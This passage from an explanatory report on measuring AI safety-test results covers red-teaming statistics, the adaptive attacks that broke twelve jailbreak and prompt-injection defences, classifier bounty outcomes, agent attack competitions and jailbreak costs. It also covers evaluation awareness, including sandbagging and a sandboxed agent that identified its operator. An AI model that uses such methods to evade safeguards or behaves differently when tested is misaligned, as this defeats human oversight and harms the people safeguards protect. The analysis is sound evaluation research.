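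Nine successes in ten tries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The control also has to resemble the system under test, and a fault that a developer planted may be easier to trigger than one that arose in training. Estimating *q*₀ is harder still, because the testers need a system they already know to be acceptable, which is what the test was meant to establish. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit for *q*₀, which may make the clean result look weaker than it is.

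According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their testers succeeded against them. Reporting this would take little extra work. A system card stating that experts found nothing would be far more useful if it also stated how often the same experts, with the same time and tools, found a fault known to be present.

### What counts as one trial

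An expert who types 100 prompts, choosing each one in light of the last reply, has run one trial. The prompts are not independent, because one wrong idea about how the helper works can spoil all of them. If the school counted them as 100 clean trials, it could use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 3%. But one clean trial only rules out a success rate above 95% for campaigns of this kind, and five clean campaigns only rule out a rate above 45%. To get a second trial, somebody else has to start again without seeing the first expert's notes. For an automated attack, this means a fresh start with a new random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by miscounting adaptive prompts.

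An expert campaign counts only once, but it is still valuable because an expert has a high chance of finding a fault if there is one. A positive control can show how high that chance is.

Fixed lists have a milder form of the same problem, because their authors often write many prompts from a few templates. If the helper refuses to give an answer in a play about a teacher, it will probably refuse in a play about a headmaster too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

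1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones and the limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With 25 per family, the 520 prompts are worth only about 153, and the limit is about 2%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends models that let the failure rate vary from family to family. There is also a practical snag. A clean result has no failures in it from which to estimate *ρ*, so the testers have to take the figure from an earlier test or assume a cautious one.

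Published results often lack the numbers for even a rough correction. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would see one.

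### The older limit from aviation

Engineers who build aircraft software faced the same problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that critical systems in civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The official requirement exempted software faults, but they argue that it should not have. Even a system that just meets the requirement has about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

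Even with many copies running at once, testing can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve this problem, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In one dataset that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing testing time nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each appeared only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence from earlier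 tests doesn't fully carry over. The same applies when a developer retrains a language model after each round of red teaming.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet such extreme requirements. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

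Chatbots are easier to test than flight controls in that tests can run much faster than real use. A flight control program receives ten or more inputs a second, and its tests run at about the speed of real flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a first failure would drop from over a million years to 1.3 years. A developer can likewise run thousands of chatbot conversations at once and cover a year of one user's questions in minutes.

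This advantage shrinks when the chatbot has many users. To show at 95% confidence that a system will fail less than once on average in *N* uses, testers need more than 3*N* clean trials, because *n* clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If people send a chatbot a billion messages a day, showing that it will fail less than once a day on average takes three billion independent clean prompts, all resembling real messages, and a judge reliable enough to check three billion replies.

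### Estimating what testers have not found

Testers usually find some failures and then want to know how many kinds they have not yet found. Ecologists ask a similar question about species, and both can use a method that Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose testers make 10,000 random attempts against the homework helper and sort the failures into kinds, such as plays, translations and fake teacher accounts. Twelve kinds turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt shows a kind not seen before is

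12/10,000 = 0.12%.

Of the 10,000 attempts, exactly 12 showed a kind of failure that appeared in no other attempt. Each of those 12 would have revealed a new kind of failure if it had come last. If the next attempt is another random draw, it should have about the same chance, 12 in 10,000, of revealing a new kind.

Unlike the rule of three, this estimate uses the failures that testers found. If they had found 40 kinds of failure at least a dozen times each, they would have reason to think they had missed little, but if they had found each kind only once, they would have reason to expect many more. If the testers' attempts resemble pupils' questions, a rate of 0.12% at 3,000 questions a day means that pupils would run into unknown kinds of failure about three or four times a day.

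The estimate gives the combined probability of all the unseen kinds of failure. The school can't tell from it how many kinds there are, or whether any is worse than those already found. The estimate also depends on how the testers sort failures. If they filed all 12 unusual ones under "tricks involving fiction", no kind would appear exactly once, and the estimate would drop to zero even though the helper hadn't changed. So an estimate of zero doesn't prove that no unseen kinds remain. Testers should at least settle on their categories before they start.

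The larger problem is that red teams don't search at random. An attacker who finds that plays work will naturally try ten more. A kind of failure that would have appeared once now appears eleven times, so it no longer counts towards the estimate, even though nobody has learned anything about the kinds still hidden.

Software testers know this problem from fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of strange inputs. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and make variations on them. Marcel Böhme and colleagues found that estimates designed for random fuzzing seriously understate the remaining risk when the search is guided in this way, because the chance of reaching a particular fault rises as the fuzzer collects more of these inputs. They call this distortion adaptive bias.

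Automated red teaming often works in a similar way, with a language model improving on its own best attacks, so a Good-Turing estimate from such a campaign is probably too low. A developer could avoid this bias by making some attempts at random, independently of earlier results, and using only those for the estimate. The random attempts would find failures at a lower rate but give a more accurate estimate of those still undiscovered.

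### Learning from near misses

The rule of three counts each attempt only as a success or a failure. But some failed prompts come much closer to succeeding than others, and testers can measure how close.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, choosing the most probable next word at every step, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it replied harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the model that did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

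With so many replies, even a very accurate judge could produce such figures by mistake. If it flagged one in every 10,000 harmless replies, about 63% of the requests would get at least one false alarm. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but the exact percentages are still somewhat uncertain.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They take the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, measure how quickly the probability rises from the tenth to the first, and extend the trend to a larger number of prompts. Engineers use much the same method to estimate the height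 of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plots it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect the highest scores to fall nearly on a straight line. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and uses it to estimate the score that one prompt in *n* should exceed.

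Suppose, as an invented example, that testers try 1,000 prompts on the helper. The best tenth of the prompts each have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of working, the best hundredth at least 1 in 10,000, and the best single prompt 1 in 100. Each tenfold step takes the square root of the previous probability, which gives a straight line on the plot. If the line continues, the best of 10,000 prompts should work about one time in ten, and the best of 100,000 about one time in three. If the testers had taken only one reply per prompt, they would very probably have had a clean result and no warning of this.

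To test the method, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used a version of Claude without the usual refusals to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested these prompts on four versions of Claude. In most of the experiments, they calculated how likely the model was to give one particular harmful reply. This takes a single pass through the model, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be.

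The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

However, these forecasts are imprecise, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. The absolute errors were still small because the probabilities were mostly tiny, and a developer may not care whether the worst prompt works once in a billion tries or once in a trillion.

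That harmful reply was also only one of many that would have been dangerous. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword indicating useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

These experiments assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they couldn't check this.

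### How the forecasts held up

Sampling thousands of replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues sample fewer replies by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

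An innocent change in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely to another.

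Angell and colleagues report that their estimates reliably predicted the risk from prompts outside the test, but this was a fairly easy trial. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random and used 30% to forecast the risk from the rest. Nearly every request must have had rewordings in both groups, and the forecast covered only a little over twice as many prompts as the test contained.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method of Jones and colleagues on prompts closer to real use, which people had typed to a chatbot and a filter had marked as toxic. They calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models they tested, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the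 forecast from 250 prompts for the worst of 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

Random error alone doesn't explain this. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that with ten points on the line, chance tends to make the forecast too high, which is consistent with only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts being too low. When a forecast is too low, it is usually because the points for the most dangerous prompts curve upward away from the line, or because the test missed a rare kind of prompt that occurs in real use. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the prompts for each substance, so their prompts were probably much more alike than those of real users, and a small test was less likely to miss a whole kind.

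Curve fitting cannot make up for a test that lacks the relevant kind of prompt. If an assistant fails on a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million, a test of a million ordinary prompts will probably include none of that kind, and the scores may show no sign of the failure. Good-Turing estimates could help by indicating the share of real use that a test may have missed, provided that testers draw the prompts from that use at random and sort them by kind.

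Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it so that its failures on a small set of prompts predict its worst failures on a larger one. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not seen in training. The risk is that a model learns to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password in the second word of its reply when only the first word is scored. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before training and the same number afterwards. Before training, 388 replies leaked the password, 170 of them only after the first word or word fragment. After training, none did. If the replies count as independent, the rule of three puts the leak rate below about one in 2,700 for that game and those kinds of attack.

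## Do test results hold against attackers who adapt?

Estimates based on tests that found no failures assume that later attacks will resemble the ones testers tried. A similar assumption is reasonable for accidents, since turbulence doesn't change in response to an aircraft's design, but attackers study their targets. A developer has to choose and test its safeguards before releasing the system, and an attacker can then choose an attack suited to those safeguards.

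Suppose the homework helper resists 999 out of 1,000 kinds of trick and always fails on the other one. Testers who pick tricks at random will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, but a pupil who has found the trick that works will use it every evening and get an answer every time. The testers' figure is an average across all the tricks, so it doesn't show how often the helper fails when someone keeps using the one that works.

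An adaptive attacker studies a particular safeguard and changes method in response. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's rules for military ciphers, published in 1883.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, including 2% for MetaSecAlign. They had usually tested with fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs on small budgets. When the team ran a standard list of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of them.

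The team then picked the method it thought most likely to work against each defence and gave it plenty of computing power.

| How the defence works | Defence | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% success for each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Success in every case tried |
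| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check on the model | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Some of the increase comes from the number of tries, since a fixed list gives each attack only one. Nasr and colleagues would probably accept this, because real attackers can keep trying too. They say they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also warn that the rates are not comparable between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the 12. Errors by the judging program probably don't explain the high rates, since the team checked the attacks by hand.

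More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken if any one participant got through, which is reasonable because a released system also faces many attackers. A developer whose automated attacks all fail should therefore not assume that people would fail too.

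When a team that usually breaks defences fails to break one, the failure can be evidence that the defence works, though not proof. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Like Dijkstra's point about bugs, this is correct about proof, but it is too pessimistic about evidence. A team that has broken 12 defences out of 12 probably breaks at least 78% of defences like these, so its failure to break a thirteenth would be informative, unless it breaks good defences as often as weak ones.

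### Anthropic's first bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic has repeatedly tested its constitutional classifiers and published both successes and failures. These filters check what users send to a model and what the model replies. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful requests in a field, so a novice could use one to get help through a long technical process.

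*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test, in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's web summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

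Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to, but it relied on an implementation error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. The best attempt produced six answers in full detail.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for ordinary use, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

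Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged participants to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. On the last two days four participants did, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

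The results of the bounty and the public challenge are compatible. All 183 bounty participants failed. Each ran roughly one trial, so by the rule of three, the success rate for such people under those conditions is below about 1.6%. In the public challenge, one of 339 people succeeded, a rate of 0.3%. If every bounty participant had had that same 0.3% chance, there would still have been a 58% chance that all 183 failed. This calculation is rough because the challenge used a different version of the classifiers and different questions, and its participants were not equally skilled.

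The bounty therefore showed that universal jailbreaks of the prototype were hard to find, and probably out of reach for most people who tried, but it didn't rule them out. Before the challenge ended, Anthropic had written that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak". A reader who took "over 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" to mean that none existed would have been wrong within days about a closely related system.

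The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could investigate users who keep triggering them and fix weaknesses.

### Later versions of the classifiers

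*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retested the previous generation and then tested three newer designs. Participants had eight target questions. The team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Prompts from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million prompts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
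|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads requests and replies together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The finders of the four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation of classifiers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. In the first bounty, participants had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak against an early version of the same basic design. The versions differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but attackers had also had more time to learn how such classifiers fail.

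The two-stage version followed the same pattern as the first bounty, on a smaller scale. Its bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore did not hold against better-equipped attackers.

The production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the lowest rate in the table, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the rate of the two designs before it, 198,000 prompts would produce no more than one vulnerability nearly half the time, so chance could easily explain the difference. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would produce no more than one about one time in nine. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, less than half the time the public spent on the February challenge.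 If universal jailbreaks turned up once per 3,700 hours, as they did in that challenge, there would be about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours.

There is stronger evidence that the newer designs are better as a group. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in them across 993,000 prompts, less than half the old rate. If the prompts were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 20. But the prompts aren't fully independent, and the questions and payments changed between tests. The production version is also far cheaper to run, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. A low refusal rate matters because a developer may switch off a safeguard that annoys its customers.

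Jailbreaks may also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with another. An attacker might therefore get past the filter and still receive bad advice, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could reduce answer quality less.

### A month of attacks on AI agents

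Attackers have more ways to exploit agents than chatbots, because agents read outside material and can act on it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports the results of a public competition to attack agents built on 22 language models. Almost 2,000 people took part between 8 March and 6 April 2025, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The competition had 44 scenarios with simulated tools, in which an agent might leak a patient's records or make a forbidden purchase.

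Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate was 12.7% by user session and 100% by kind of forbidden behaviour, because participants made every model break its rules in every way the organisers had asked for. The 100% figure is the most worrying for a company whose agent can move money, since one success may be enough to cause a loss. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

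The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. One attempt per behaviour produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts per behaviour, the share was close to 100% for most models. Two of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so nobody had designed the attacks for them.

These figures show how few attempts an attack needs once somebody has found it, and that it often works on models from other companies too. They don't mean that an attacker starting from nothing needs only ten attempts, because the 4,700 attacks were the best of 1.8 million and other people had already found them.

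More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared attack success rates from the competition with models' scores on a science benchmark. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will resist attacks that work on their current one.

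### Measuring the effort

If patient attackers can break almost any system, how much work an attack takes is more useful for release decisions than whether an attack is possible, because the work required varies enormously between systems and developers can increase it.

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had found one in every system whose safeguards AISI had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model. But the jailbreaks were taking longer to find. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

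This comparison rests on only two timings. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour, however many have already passed, one success after seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. Under the same assumption, if the two systems were equally hard to break, the newer one would take at least 40 times as long to break in only about one in 40 comparisons. So the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

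In spring 2026, AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against requests for help with hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a universal jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious request in the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also says about six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the system before those updates.

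The slightly shorter time, six hours rather than seven, isn't evidence that safeguards got worse, because the earlier test concerned biology, which developers defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, gives a time of about ten minutes for some less protected content. It also reports that, among recent models from different companies, some take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. A single time for "frontier AI" would hide these differences, so a useful result specifies the model, the subject and the kind of access.

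Other testers measure effort in money. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding an attack that worked across every subject tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It estimates that finding one with this toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

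FAR.AI's technical paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), points out that the average cost per jailbreak can mislead, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose testers spend $10,000 and find 100 jailbreaks, an average of $100 each. If the 100 are unrelated and turn up at a steady rate, an attacker should also expect to pay about $100 for the first. But if they are all small variations on one idea that took $9,900 to find, the attacker would have to pay about $9,900. The paper therefore separately estimates the cost of finding one jailbreak.

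A grader that misses successful attacks also makes a model look more expensive to break than it is. When people checked the automatic grader, they found that it had missed 21 of 85 harmful replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model may still answer some harmful requests even when a universal jailbreak is hard to find. Franco (2026) ran an automated attack, with no human expert involved, and got harmful answers to 11.5% of the goals tested on Claude Opus 4.8 and at worst 6.1% on Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is one of the two models that FAR.AI couldn't break. The two findings are consistent, because an attack that works on about one request in 16 is far from universal. It might be enough for someone who wants one harmful paragraph, but it would not be enough for a weapons project that requires help with 20 steps.

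### When effort is a sound measure

Comparing the effort needed to break different systems works best when the same team attacks each system from scratch, with the same tools and definition of success. Several teams are better than one, and the results have to include attempts that ran out of time. If five experts each have 40 hours to attack the homework helper, and one succeeds after three hours while the other four fail, reporting "three hours to break" is misleading because it leaves out the four failures.

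Testers also have to match the skill and time of the attackers in the threat model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that its prices are for a low-effort attacker, and that real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models.

Making an attack take many attempts protects a system better if the developer monitors for attacks. Suppose every blocked attempt carries a 1% chance that the developer suspends the account. An attacker who needs 200 attempts would have only about a 13% chance of avoiding suspension. If the attacker can open new accounts freely, or tries out the attack on an unmonitored copy of the system, the extra attempts require little more than time.

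Developers' claims about robustness often omit how much effort an attack takes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on replays of earlier jailbreaks and new rounds of automated attacks. It doesn't state how many hours or dollars an attack takes, so a buyer can't tell whether attackers who needed an hour now need two hours or a month.

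### Sharing, automation and weaker models

Finding an attack and using it are separate costs, and only the first is high. If finding one takes *D* minutes, using it takes *u* minutes, and *N* people share it, the average cost per person is

*D*/*N* + *u*.

If an attack takes seven hours to find and five minutes to use, and 100 people share it, the average time per person is about nine minutes. Likewise, one determined pupil can spend a month finding an attack on the homework helper and then post it in the class chat.

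In AISI's comparison, for example, the system that took ten minutes to break had a weakness that was already public, so most of the work had been done before the timing began. The second system took seven hours because the experts had to invent a new attack. If somebody published that attack and the developer did nothing, the next attacker might need only minutes, and most of the fortyfold improvement would be gone. The protection therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer learns about new attacks and blocks them, which requires testing and monitoring after release.

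Automation reduces the effort needed to find attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When Franco's attack program succeeded, it usually needed only one or two rounds of refinement. Once a program does the searching, expert hours are no longer a good measure of effort, and testers should instead report the amount of computing used and the number of queries. The query count is particularly useful because the developer can see the queries arriving.

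Oathout and colleagues pointed out that attackers can also switch to a more permissive model. If one model costs $14,000 to break and another costs $58, and both can help with the task, the first model's resistance adds little protection for society. That resistance still matters to the company that runs the model, and it matters more if the second model is less capable. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because users can remove their safeguards cheaply and developers can't fix copies already downloaded.

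Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure in the way a good cipher is if a cluster of computers can break it in a day. AISI agrees that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, but values the delay they cause. Capabilities that only the leading models have today will become cheaper to reproduce. Strong safeguards on those models can give others time to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software, though a few months' delay is worth having only if they use it.

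## Does a system behave in tests as it does in use?

If testers spend $14,000 to break a system, attackers can expect a similar cost only when the deployed system resembles the tested one. The two often differ in the prompts they receive and in the tools and safeguards around the model. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use.

### Test prompts and real prompts

Kaur measured how closely the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity score counted shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, and another used a small language model to compare meanings. On both scores, prompts from the same benchmark were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (just under 0.06). The two benchmarks were also about as different from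 each other as from the real queries, so running both doesn't bring a developer's tests much closer to real use.

Any specialised collection of prompts would show some of this gap. The questions on a fractions worksheet resemble each other more than they resemble everything pupils ask in a year, and two of those pupils' questions picked at random may also have little in common. Similarity scores also don't show whether a model fails on the same prompts.

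Kaur also points out that applying a clean result to other kinds of prompts requires an extra assumption. If the school tests its homework helper only on maths, the helper might still give away every answer on French homework.

Most people in the LMSYS collection, however, were using a chatbot in ordinary ways, while the benchmarks imitate people trying to misuse one. A benchmark could therefore differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks. Kaur makes no claim about how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of them to use for comparison. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

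Even prompts from real users can be unrepresentative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on real conversations that OpenAI chose because its earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't reflect average traffic. Testers can use such a collection to check whether a new model has improved on hard cases, but not to estimate how often it will fail in everyday use.

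### A model is only part of a product

How much harm a failure does depends on what the system can access. If the homework helper obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, a teacher gets an irrelevant poem. The helper might send that poem to every parent if it can also use the school's mailbox.

Instructions from the product's developer can change the failure rate too. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office tasks that involved vague requests and confusing permissions. It ran the tests with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default.

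| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall failure rate by more than half but made little difference to that of its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Sol failed more than five times as often as Astra without the policy and less than three times as often with it. A company that builds a product on one of these models and writes its own instructions can't assume that either set of figures applies to its product.

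A product may also have weaknesses that neither its model nor its ordinary software has alone. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two software flaws but at first thought they were useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, which worked about half the time. This let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Separate tests of the model and the software might have missed this attack, because the software flaws seemed harmless on their own.

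Test conditions can make an attack easier or harder than it would be in use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI, a UK institute, had models attack a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run. A typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

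Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and one of the network's Windows protections, no security staff were there to respond, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI says better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. The network also had no real users, cloud login services or ageing software, and it is unclear whether this helped the models or the defence.

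The result is strong evidence that these models can carry out a long attack by themselves. It is much weaker evidence that a criminal with an ordinary account could break into a bank, since the account comes with safeguards and the bank has its own defences. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

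### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. A model with this ability may behave differently in tests than in use. For example, it might follow rules in a test that it would break in use, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Evidence that a model recognises a test doesn't prove that it does either.

Test environments can contain many clues about who is running the test. In April 2026 AISI described placing an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

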